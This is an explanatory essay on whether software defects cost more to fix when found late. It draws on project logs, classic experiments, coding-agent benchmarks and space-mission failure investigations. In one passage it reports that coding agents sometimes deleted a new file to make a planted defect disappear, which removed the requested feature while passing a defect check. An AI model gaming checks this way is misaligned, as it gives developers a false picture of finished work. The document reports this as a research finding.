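The two parts get different ranks only if they pass two further checks. The first draws repeated random samples from the data and requires 99 per cent confidence that the difference is not due to chance. The second requires A12 to be at least 0.6. A12 is the probability that a randomly chosen time from one part is longer than a randomly chosen time from the other, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 when neither part tends to have longer times. If the parts pass both checks, the procedure tries to divide each of them again. Otherwise all the groups in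 the list share one rank.

Of the 31 combinations of phases, 30 got rank 1. The exception was planning defects that teams removed in unit test. Requirements defects all got rank 1, even though the time for them rose from 13 minutes to 33.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

This is strong evidence against the steep curve for projects like these. One widely copied version of the curve shows a 40-fold rise between requirements and acceptance test. The logs contain tens of thousands of defects, so a rise that large should have been obvious in the medians without a statistical test.

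The evidence against a small rise is much weaker. Greg Wilson, who reviewed the paper for It Will Never Work in Theory, had taught the exponential curve for over twenty years before telling his readers that "it ain't so". He was right about the curve, but the study doesn't rule out the general idea that late fixes take longer. The researchers hypothesized that "Delayed issues are not harder to resolve", which a failure to find a significant difference can't establish. They concluded, more carefully, that nobody can assume the effect always holds.

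They had also defined "very much more" effort strictly, as more than the effort at all earlier phases combined. A cost that doubles at every phase meets this definition, since 8 is more than 1 + 2 + 4. But a cost that grows by 40 per cent at every phase fails it from the third phase on, even though after five steps it is more than five times its original size. Boehm's flatter line for small projects would therefore not count as a delayed issue effect, although a fivefold rise would justify many early reviews.

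The tables show signs of a modest rise. In all ten combinations where teams removed defects in integration, system or acceptance test, the median is higher than at the earliest phase for the same kind of defect, mostly by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. If delay made no difference, some of the ten would probably be lower. The ten are not independent, because several are compared with the same earliest-phase median, but chance seems an unlikely explanation.

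Medians also hide expensive defects. Suppose that 95 per cent of late defects take as long to fix as early ones, and the other 5 per cent take a hundred times as long. The median and the 90th percentile hardly move. A12 is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.525, so the ranking test puts early and late defects in the same rank. But a company pays for the total time, and the average late fix takes about six times as long as an early one (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100).

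Menzies and colleagues replied that if very slow fixes were common, they would appear in the upper percentiles. To some extent they do, since the 90th percentile fix time for requirements defects rises from 42 minutes at requirements review to 126 at system test, a ratio of 3, compared with 1.85 for the medians. The spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles at system test is 108 minutes, so at least a quarter of those defects took 108 minutes or more. At requirements review, only a tenth took more than 42. The published tables stop at the 90th percentile, so a reader can't calculate how much the slowest tenth added to the total fix time.

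The researchers also looked for the effect in smaller sets of similar projects. None showed an exponential rise, but the two largest sets had only 17 and 12 projects. The researchers concluded that they could not check for the effect within such sets.

### When a test finds few defects

The way the researchers calculated time per defect could produce a rise by itself, as in the earlier example of a test team that spends 1,000 hours on every phase. If a test takes a fixed *F* minutes to set up and run, it finds *n* defects and each repair takes *r* minutes, then

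time per defect = *F*/*n* + *r*.

Suppose each repair takes 8 minutes, no matter when the defect is found. An inspection that takes 40 minutes of reading and finds 20 defects averages 2 + 8 = 10 minutes per defect. An integration test that takes 100 minutes of fixed work and finds 4 defects averages 25 + 8 = 33 minutes per defect. The logged time per defect is 3.3 times as high for the integration test, even though the repairs are no harder.

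Menzies and colleagues acknowledged that their method can exaggerate the cost per defect when a phase has few defects and a lot of overhead. This strengthens their case against the steep curve, because the late figures are low even with any exaggeration. It also means the rises in the tables may partly, or even mostly, reflect the fixed cost of testing.

The distortion grows as a team's inspections improve. If the inspectors in this example catch two of the four defects that used to reach the integration test, the time per defect in that test rises from 33 minutes to 58. A manager watching this figure might think that late fixes had started taking longer, when the team just has fewer of them to make. Catching those two defects in the inspection doesn't save time in this example, because each repair still takes 8 minutes and the team still has to run the test.

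For a related reason, the 2.54 in the table is not comparable to the break-even ratio of 2.7 for the 400-hour review described earlier. That ratio compared only repair times and counted the review separately, while the minutes in these logs already include review time. In the earlier example, spreading the 400 hours over the 120 defects adds 3.3 hours to each 2-hour early correction. Removing a defect early then takes 5.3 hours, the same as a late correction at break-even. So when the early figure includes the review, the break-even ratio is 1, as long as the late figure leaves out test time that the team would have spent anyway.

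### Small projects that ended at delivery

The logs stop at acceptance test, so they don't include the cost of correcting a product that customers already use. Menzies and colleagues argued that this matters less than it seems, because the older sources reported steep rises well before delivery. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who defends the whole curve, but it doesn't apply to the manufacturer of the infusion pump, whose costs jump at delivery.

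Most of the projects were also small. According to the paper's summary table, the median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. Among the 117 projects that counted lines of code, the median was about 4,200. Only 36 projects ran from requirements to system test. In a two-month project, a requirements defect found in system test is only a few weeks old, so people have had little time to build on it. If Boehm's explanation for the rising cost is right, delay should have only a small effect in such projects.

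The Team Software Process may have reduced the effect further. The researchers, two of whom worked for the SEI, argued that the process mainly gives a team a better way to log its work. But it also trains developers to check their own work against a list of their past mistakes and then have colleagues inspect it. Teams in the study removed 44 per cent of their defects before coding. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the process as built to reduce risk, and they make no claim about projects that don't use it. The logs therefore show that some teams can keep the cost of late fixes low, but they don't separate the effects of the method, modern tools and project size.

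### Late defects are different defects

These logs have the same weakness as the company records behind Boehm's curve, because the defects that teams removed late may have been harder to fix from the start.

In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared defects that reach users with defects that testing catches. They collected about 7,000 of each from the same open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. The clearest difference was the age of the code. When one escaped defect and one caught defect in C and C++ were paired at random, the escaped defect was in older code about 81 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The escaped defects in C and C++ were also in functions that developers had changed more often. The researchers suggested that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions, which developers have to work out when they fix an escaped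 defect.

Unlike the SEI's logs, the data from these projects allow a comparison of defects found before and after release. The median time from opening a report to closing it was 14 days for defects found before release. After release, it was 25 days in C and C++ and 28 in Java. This is calendar time, so the rough doubling could reflect twice the effort or reports waiting longer for someone to work on them. The median number of people involved stayed at two in C and C++ and rose from two to three in Java, and the corrections themselves were only slightly larger after release.

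Even if effort did double, the age of the code might explain the increase, rather than the delay. Programmers may need longer because the defect is in an old and heavily modified function, in which case they would have needed longer before release too. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to put the same defect into a system and vary how long it stays there.

### Records that show a rise

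Derek Jones found that cost rose with delay in the logs of another project that used the Team Software Process. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes the collection these logs come from, which the SEI assembled to study tools that search code for mistakes. The project, numbered 615, had more recorded tasks than any other in the collection. It included safety-critical components, and its team did the requirements work itself, whereas many teams receive requirements from others and mainly write code.

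In a post on his blog, The Shape of Code, Jones plotted the fix times of about 7,000 defects from this project against the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. He fitted a curve in which fix time grows with the square root of that number. On that curve, a defect found four phases after the mistake takes twice as long to fix as one found a single phase after. From one phase to five, the curve rises by a factor of 2.2, while Boehm's line for large projects rises by a factor of about 40.

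Jones treated the gaps between neighbouring phases as equal and decided for himself which phase each smaller activity belonged to. He thought a more sophisticated model might change the shape of the curve, but that the curve would probably still slope upwards. Because the software was safety-critical, the team recorded every mistake, including small ones that programmers elsewhere would probably have corrected without telling anyone. Many of the fixes took less than five minutes. Jones fitted the curve with minimum fix times of 1, 5 and 10 minutes.

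His result conflicts less with the study of 171 projects than it seems to. He plotted a separate time for each defect, so the rise he found does not come from dividing the fixed cost of a test by a few defects. Fitting one curve to 7,000 defects can also reveal a gentle slope that a ranking test on separate groups would miss. His rise, roughly a factor of two, is also close to the one for requirements defects in the larger study. But his data come from one project, and its late defects may have been harder to fix from the start.

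Much higher ratios came from a series of online workshops that Forrest Shull and colleagues held with industry experts and reported in 2002. Participants from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 137:1 and 117:1 between defects corrected after delivery and defects corrected early, both for large projects. Shull and three co-authors later pointed out in their study of 171 projects that nobody can check these ratios because the participants did not provide their data. The 2002 report also included figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center for certain noncritical defects, which took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

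Both sets of figures could be right. The ratios above 100 are for large projects and include the move into operation, while NASA's ratio of 1.25 is for defects not considered critical. A 1998 Hughes Aircraft report gave the effort, by phase, to fix over 66,000 defects. Its tables are partly illegible, but Menzies and colleagues read them as evidence that the cost need not rise exponentially, or even rise at every phase.

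The widest range comes from Stecklein and colleagues (2004) at the Johnson Space Center, who estimated costs for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a military aircraft and a small communications satellite. They estimated that a requirements error that costs 1 unit to correct during the requirements phase costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacturing, 21 to 78 during integration and test, and between 29 and more than 1,500 in operation. The low and high estimates for operation could justify very different levels of spending on early checks.

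Stecklein and colleagues supported their work with a table of nine sets of earlier figures, which they presented as study results. Menzies and colleagues looked up the sources and found that only Boehm's 1981 book used data from real projects. Of the other eight sets, four were made-up examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, one came with no data, and one extrapolated from the number of defects in a single project. The last had no entry in the bibliography, so nobody could trace it.

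This criticism applies to the earlier figures that Stecklein and colleagues collected and does not refute their own estimates. Menzies and colleagues still counted the paper among nine sources that drew on real projects. A steep rise is also more plausible for a satellite than for a banking website, because engineers may have to rebuild hardware during manufacturing and can't reach it after launch, so it would be a mistake to use the satellite's ratio in a plan for the website.

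### More code from AI tools, but few more releases

All of these logs come from projects where people wrote the code. AI tools have since made code much quicker to write, which could change what a team spends on checking. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

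They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: line completion as the programmer types, agents that work under supervision and agents that work alone. Commits, or recorded sets of changes to the code, rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of releases by 30 per cent. Developers therefore made roughly 2.2 times as many commits per release as before.

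The researchers explain the gap with a model in which people have to review what an AI agent produces. If the agent produces *a* units of work and a developer spends *h* hours reviewing at *φ* units per hour, the useful output is the smaller of *a* and *φh*, so more code from the agent doesn't increase it once the reviewers are fully occupied.

Each later stage, such as combining changes or preparing a release, also needs human effort. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If a 1 per cent increase in code raises the next stage's output by half a per cent, then at that elasticity even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output by only (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) − 1, or 26 per cent, without more human effort.

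The data fit this model, but the researchers assumed that unreviewed work has no value and did not measure how long anyone spent reviewing. Other explanations are possible. A team that releases monthly will make the same number of releases however many commits go into each one. Some of the extra commits may be small or unnecessary. Demand could also be a limit, because on four app marketplaces the researchers found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not discovered them yet.

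Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, reads the same results as evidence that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to checking it, and uses the term "verification tax" for the cost of reviews, tests, rework and failures that get through. He synthesizes other people's work and adds no measurements of his own. He cites a figure from Google, where a developer spends about an hour of active work on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it. If every change still took an hour, a developer who produced two and a half times as many changes would need two and a half times as many hours to get them through review. Nobody has shown that the time per change stays the same when an agent writes the code or when another AI tool helps with the review.

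Demirer and colleagues' results therefore make it plausible that a team's total spending on checks will grow as it adopts these tools. They are not evidence that each defect costs more to remove, or that delay raises that cost. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. GitHub's records of commits and releases do not include how many minutes a reviewer spent on a change or the phase in which a defect entered it. The developers in the 171 projects had logged both by hand.

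## Experiments with developers and with coding agents

A team removes each defect only once, so project logs can't show whether a different kind of check would have found it sooner. An experimenter can keep a program and its defects the same and change only the check. Researchers have run such experiments with programmers for decades and now also run them with coding agents, which are AI systems that take a written request, change the code and report back when finished.

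### Reading code and running it

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), Basili and Selby had 74 people look for 34 defects in four programs of 145 to 365 lines. Forty-two were students at the University of Maryland, and 32 were professionals at NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. The journal version followed in 1987.

Each person used three techniques, each on a different program. For code reading, they had the specification and the source code but could not run anything. They worked out what each small piece of code did, combined their findings into a description of the whole program and compared it with the specification. For functional testing, they could run the program but not see its code, and they chose inputs from the specification, including values at the edge of each permitted range. For structural testing, they studied the code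 and chose inputs until every statement had run. They received the specification only after that, to compare with the output.

The researchers rotated the techniques and programs so that a talented tester or an easy program would not favour one technique. Everyone in a group worked on the same program on the same day, so nobody could pass on hints. The professionals' averages were:

| Technique | Defects found per program | Defects found per hour |
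|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Functional testing | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Structural testing | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The professionals found 1.24 more defects per program by reading than the average for the two kinds of testing (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). Habit can't explain this, because they had mostly used functional testing in their jobs. The students' results were less clear. In a group of 29, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while a group of 13 showed no significant difference. Neither student group found defects significantly faster by reading. A manager therefore can't assume that reading costs less for every team.

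People found only about half of the defects. Basili and Selby's software secretly recorded every input, so they could see where the testers missed the rest. The inputs made 68 per cent of the defects visible in the output, and the testers noticed 70 per cent of those, or about 48 per cent of the total, even though they had both the output and the specification. The testers' inputs ran 97 per cent of the programs' statements on average, but people who ran more statements did not find more defects. Structural testing was a poor way to find missing code, and 44 per cent of the people using it found no omissions.

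The professionals believed they had found 75 per cent of the defects, but they had found 50 per cent. The code readers' estimates were the most accurate, while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. A team that asks its testers whether they have tested enough may therefore stop too early.

Basili and Selby left out defects in requirements and specifications, so they compared only verification methods. Lott and Rombach classify reading as verification and running tests as validation. But by Boehm's two questions, all three techniques are verification, because each compares a program with its specification.

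### Giving reviewers a role

People can also read requirements before any code exists. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili reported that reviews catch between 31 and 93 per cent of defects. They attributed this range to the number and type of reviews, the size and complexity of the system, and the share of defects that are easier to find by running the program.

A team can improve on this by giving reviewers specific procedures instead of asking them to look for mistakes in general. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads from one point of view. For the infusion pump, one might write a test for every requirement while another plans a night shift on the ward. According to Boehm and Basili, perspective-based reviews find 35 per cent more defects than undirected reviews, with improvements of 15 to 50 per cent across studies of requirements, designs and user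 interfaces.

A 35 per cent gain would raise the number of defects caught in the 400-hour review described earlier from 120 to 162 out of 200. If the directed review took no longer, the break-even cost-to-fix ratio would fall from about 2.7 to 2.2. The gain can't be the same for every team, because a team that already catches 93 per cent of defects would have to catch 126 per cent.

Directed reading might also help with validation. The reviewer who plans a night shift, for example, might ask what happens when the pharmacy sends a stronger bag. Boehm and Basili didn't say how many of the additional defects were missing needs like this. A review's yield is its share of the known defects, so a need that nobody ever notices doesn't lower it.

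### Specifications and prototypes

Few experiments have compared ways of finding out what to build. In one, *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984), seven teams at UCLA developed the same program of 2,000 to 4,000 instructions. Four teams wrote specifications before the final program, and three built prototypes.

The prototyping teams' products performed about as well as the specifying teams', with roughly 40 per cent less code and 45 per cent less effort. They were easier to learn and use but scored somewhat lower on functionality and robustness. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

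Ease of use depends on the people who will use the product, which makes it a question of validation. The result therefore gives some support to Boehm's advice to build prototypes early. The savings are harder to interpret, because a product that does less needs less code, and some of the effort saved may come from the lower functionality.

Seven teams is also a very small sample. Even if the two approaches made no difference, all three prototyping teams would by chance finish with less effort than all four specifying teams in one of every 35 experiments on average, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

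Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggested another explanation for the success of both methods. Whether a team specifies or prototypes first, the final program is its second careful pass through the problem, and this may matter more than what the team produced on the first pass. The UCLA experiment couldn't test this idea because no team went straight to the final program. According to Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), most writers came to agree that projects need a mixture of specifications and prototypes, but few explained how to combine them.

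### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

A company that pays for several checks needs to know whether they miss the same defects. If two checks each catch half of the defects and miss them independently, a quarter remain. If both miss the same ones, half remain and the company has wasted its money on one of the checks.

Engineers made a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. They assumed that the versions would fail independently, so two would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

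Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked independently, using a specification that researchers had already corrected in an earlier experiment. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

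The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. To work out how often versions should fail together by chance, let *pᵢ* be the failure rate of version *i*. If failures are independent, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails are

*P₀* = (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *p₂₇*)

*P₁* = *P₀* × [*p₁*/(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*/(1 − *p₂*) + … + *p₂₇*/(1 − *p₂₇*)]

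and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. With the observed failure rates, this gives about 126 tests in a million. In fact, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

In the published counts, a single version failed 702 tests on average. Across all possible sets of three versions, at least two of the three failed together on an average of about 37 tests, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. That is a large improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the average would have been about 1 test, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

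About half of the defects appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programmers had worked independently, yet they gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

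Having a separate person do a check therefore does not make that person's mistakes independent of the first person's. Some engineers had proposed running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting any result on which they agreed, but that method would miss every mistake the two programmers shared. All the versions also share the specification, so an error in the pump's specification could lead 27 programmers to write software that doubles the dose, and a vote among their programs would not detect it.

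Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and their programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Cost had also kept most companies from writing a program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the technique again now that language models write programs cheaply.

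### Coding agents on chains of requests

Developers who give a coding agent a series of requests may not check each result before making the next request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-bench, a benchmark for studying what happens when they don't. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers had made.

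After each request, a separate program checked the agent's code with the tests the developers had added for the corresponding change and for all the earlier ones. The agent never saw these tests, and nobody told it whether its earlier work had passed. It started each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code it had left after the previous request. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten agents and gave each one eight attempts at every chain of requests.

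An agent completed a chain if the code passed all the hidden tests after the twentieth request. On average, the agents completed 51 per cent of chains, ranging from 39 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. When Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents requests one at a time, the agents completed 95 per cent.

Much of the gap between 95 and 51 per cent arises because each chain contains twenty requests, any of which can fail. If every request had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, all twenty would succeed in 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of chains. That is close to the 39 per cent of attempts in which an agent passed every request at the first try and never broke an earlier test. The 51 per cent is higher because it also includes chains in which the agent made mistakes but had repaired them by the end. The fall from 95 to 51 per cent is therefore not evidence that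 one mistake leads to others, and Cuadron and Gupta needed controls to test for that.

### Who wrote the code and whether anyone had checked it

An agent might do badly on a long chain because its own code is hard to build on, even when it is correct. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and the other by the agent. Both versions had passed the hidden tests so far. On average, the agents' success rate was only one percentage point lower on their own code. Across the eleven models in this comparison, the difference ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

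Mistakes that nobody reported made a much bigger difference. When agents received the next request straight after one, their failure rate on that request's own tests rose by 18 percentage points, to nearly three times the usual rate. Part of the increase arose because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave agents the same requests on the developers' code, where they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. After accounting for the harder requests, building on broken code still roughly doubled the failure rate.

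Further mistakes came with further harm. These failure rates are averages over the ten agents:

| Earlier requests still failing | Failure rate on the next request |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| One | 11.7% |
| Two | 17.6% |
| Three or more | 26.4% |

Some of the increase in the table probably reflects project difficulty, since an agent is more likely to accumulate three mistakes on a harder project.

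Boehm's explanation for the cost of late fixes is partly that people build further work on top of a mistake. The comparison of the same request on sound and broken code directly supports this, since the agents' undetected mistakes harmed later work. The logs from human teams could not provide this evidence because no team built the same feature on both sound and broken code. If one mistake adds about 5 failures per 100 later requests, as the first two rows of the table suggest, then leaving it in place for ten requests leads to about half an additional mistake on average.

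But the experiment measured success rates, not a cost-to-fix ratio. Measuring the ratio would require reporting the same mistake to an agent immediately in some runs and ten requests later in others, then comparing how much work each repair took. An agent with no memory of earlier conversations may also have more trouble fixing an old mistake than a programmer who remembers writing the code.

The requests in a chain also don't always build on the one before. About 89 per cent changed a file that the previous request had changed, but only 29 per cent used a function, class or module that the previous request had introduced. For all but one of the agents, the most common kind of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request.

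### Agents as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether another agent could do the checking. They paired wrong implementations with correct ones that the same agent had written for the same request, and asked each of the ten models to accept or reject them without knowing who had written them. The models could write and run their own tests. They were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

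Seven of the ten models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one in only 19 per cent of pairs.

This is not directly comparable with the median yield of 60 per cent for human reviews, which doesn't count false alarms. The agents also had a harder sample, because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had submitted it as finished and had probably already fixed the easiest mistakes.

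The models' mistakes were no more independent than those of Knight and Leveson's students. The OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52 per cent of other models'. On their first attempts, all ten agents completed the same 16 per cent of chains, and all ten failed another 16 per cent. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one of the 280 chains would be expected in each group. A developer who gives the same request to several agents and takes a vote can therefore expect much less protection than if the agents failed independently.

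### One message from outside

The simplest outside check is a person who notices that the result is wrong but doesn't say why. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by telling an agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, then giving it one chance to repair the work. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten agents and were statistically significant for seven of them.

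After an agent had repaired a mistake, it failed the next request no more often than it did on code that had always been correct. Restarting the agent without the message did not help, so the benefit came from the information in the message rather than the restart. But when agents looked for an unspecified mistake, the share of chains in which they broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

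Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as sending the bare message three times. After eight bare messages, the two models in that comparison still had more than 40 per cent of their mistakes left. Rare false alarms did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit.

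The gain of 8 points depends on somebody noticing every failure, but a developer following this advice would not have a perfect set of hidden tests to reveal them. Basili and Selby's testers overlooked nearly a third of the defects visible in the output, and a developer who tries out a feature quickly may well miss more.

The benchmark has other limits. It comes from a single preprint and covers only Python, and many of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. Language models wrote the specifications from the hidden tests. One specification in five had no successful solution in 16 attempts by two models working on it in isolation, which suggests that some descriptions may have been unclear. Cuadron and Gupta had three models check every specification against its tests, and agents working through a chain of specifications passed the difficult ones only slightly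 less often than the others. However, no person has reviewed all the specifications.

The hidden tests are also only a proxy for what the developers wanted. Cuadron and Gupta say they measured correctness against fixed tests rather than what users intended. If the developers overlooked a need, their tests would pass a program that doesn't meet it, and tests in other benchmarks have sometimes rejected correct code. BOBA-bench therefore measures what verification adds but does not cover validation.

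### Other checks on agents

Wynter's *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) also found that outside information helps. She planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most of the defects broke project rules that aren't evident from the code. Three models tried to repair the changes, first without help and then with findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of each breach and what a repair should achieve. With the findings, the share of successful runs rose from 26 to 69 per cent for the smallest model, from 46 to 90 per cent for the medium one and from 45 to 93 per cent for the largest.

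The medium model with the checker repaired the defect in twice as many runs as the largest model without it, at about a fifth of the cost per change. That cost excludes licences, and Wynter's own company makes the checker. The agents working alone also had a harder job, because they had to find the defects as well as repair them. They succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs when the defect was visible in the code, but in only 5 to 19 of 45 when it broke a rule about the project's structure or procedures. The checker helped most with defects of this second kind, where the agent had to be told the project's requirements.

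The agents sometimes removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it, which also removed the feature the developer had asked for. The largest model did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. It never did so when given the checker's findings, but it did in 17 runs when Wynter switched off the part of the checker that looks for deleted files. These runs would pass a test that checks only whether the defect is gone, but no developer would consider them successes.

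*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Abenhaïm had an agent change a basic assumption in his own application of about 718,000 lines of code, so that a user could close a panel without stopping the AI request running in it. The agent wrote a specification and checked it against the existing code in 14 rounds. It then wrote the new code and checked it against the finished specification in 17 more rounds, using a fresh session each time. It made about 201 corrections, 85 of them to the specification, before anyone ran the program. Abenhaïm reports no bugs in his first session running the program or in roughly thirty later ones.

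This seems to conflict with the reviewers' poor performance in BOBA-bench, but the tasks were different. Abenhaïm's agent had a detailed specification and many chances to find something wrong, whereas each BOBA-bench reviewer gave a single verdict. Also, no one independent confirmed that all 201 corrections addressed real defects.

The stopping rule was also weak. Abenhaïm stopped after two rounds in a row in which the agent found nothing, although it had made ten corrections in the round before. A reviewer with a 90 per cent chance of overlooking a remaining defect will overlook it twice in a row 81 per cent of the time. The thirty sessions of use are better evidence, because they tested the program against what Abenhaïm wanted from it. But he was both the developer and the user, and he had described the need himself, so finding out what the user wanted was much easier than it would be on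 a hospital ward.

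## What accident investigations show about each kind of error

Accident investigators start from a failure and work back through the documents, tests and decisions that led to it, so they can find a need that nobody thought of. Experimenters can't, because they choose the program and the tests in advance. Four investigations, into two space missions and two types of airliner, show how much the gaps between a need, a specification and a product can differ.

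### Mars Climate Orbiter and the wrong unit

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and lost it on arrival on 23 September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the root cause was the wrong unit of measurement in one ground software file.

The orbiter used flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its solar array made the flywheels build up momentum, and small thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A ground program called Small Forces calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used to work out where the orbiter was.

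The interface specification required these figures in newton-seconds, but the program gave them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10, and the navigators read it as 10 newton-seconds. They underestimated every push by the same factor.

Each error was small, but the errors added up because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The solar array stuck out on one side, so sunlight turned the spacecraft. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The navigators aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres in the last week and to 110 in the last hours. The orbiter could not survive below 80 kilometres, and its true closest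 approach was about 57.

This was a verification failure, because the specification was right and the program did not follow it. Feeding in a thruster firing of known size and comparing the output with the specification would have revealed the mistake, but the board found no sign that anybody had run such a test from end to end. A second check was available during the flight, because the orbiter's software calculated the same pushes in the correct unit and transmitted them to Earth. The navigators learned of these data only long after launch.

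Format errors made the thruster files unusable for the first four months. Within a week of receiving corrected files in April 1999, the navigators noticed that the pushes looked too small. But they could measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line of sight from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of filing a formal report, and nobody resolved it.

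Lockheed Martin and JPL had agreed in writing on which unit to use, so a better specification would not have helped. The board therefore recommended checking all data passed between the two teams on the next mission, Mars Polar Lander, against the interface specification. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* described engineers at the two organisations who used different systems of units and failed to convert between them, which might lead a reader to conclude that the organisations had never agreed on a unit.

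NASA staff used different names for the missing check. Isbell and Savage called it end-to-end "verification" in the agency's press release, while the board wrote of testing to "validate" the software's performance and its applicability to the specification. *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a NASA safety bulletin, blames a "verification and validation process" that did not confirm that the software met its requirements. All three describe the same omitted step, comparing the software with a written document.

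### Ariane 5 and the missing trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The fault was in its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

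During those 40 seconds, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, which made the processor shut down. The backup unit could not take over because it had identical software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that had not happened.

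The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

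The unit therefore did what its specification required, including shutting down when it detected an error. In the board's words, the supplier was "only following the specification given to it". Engineers had chosen the shutdown to handle random hardware faults. Stopping a broken unit and switching to the other makes sense, but when both run the same faulty program, this design shuts down two units with working hardware at once.

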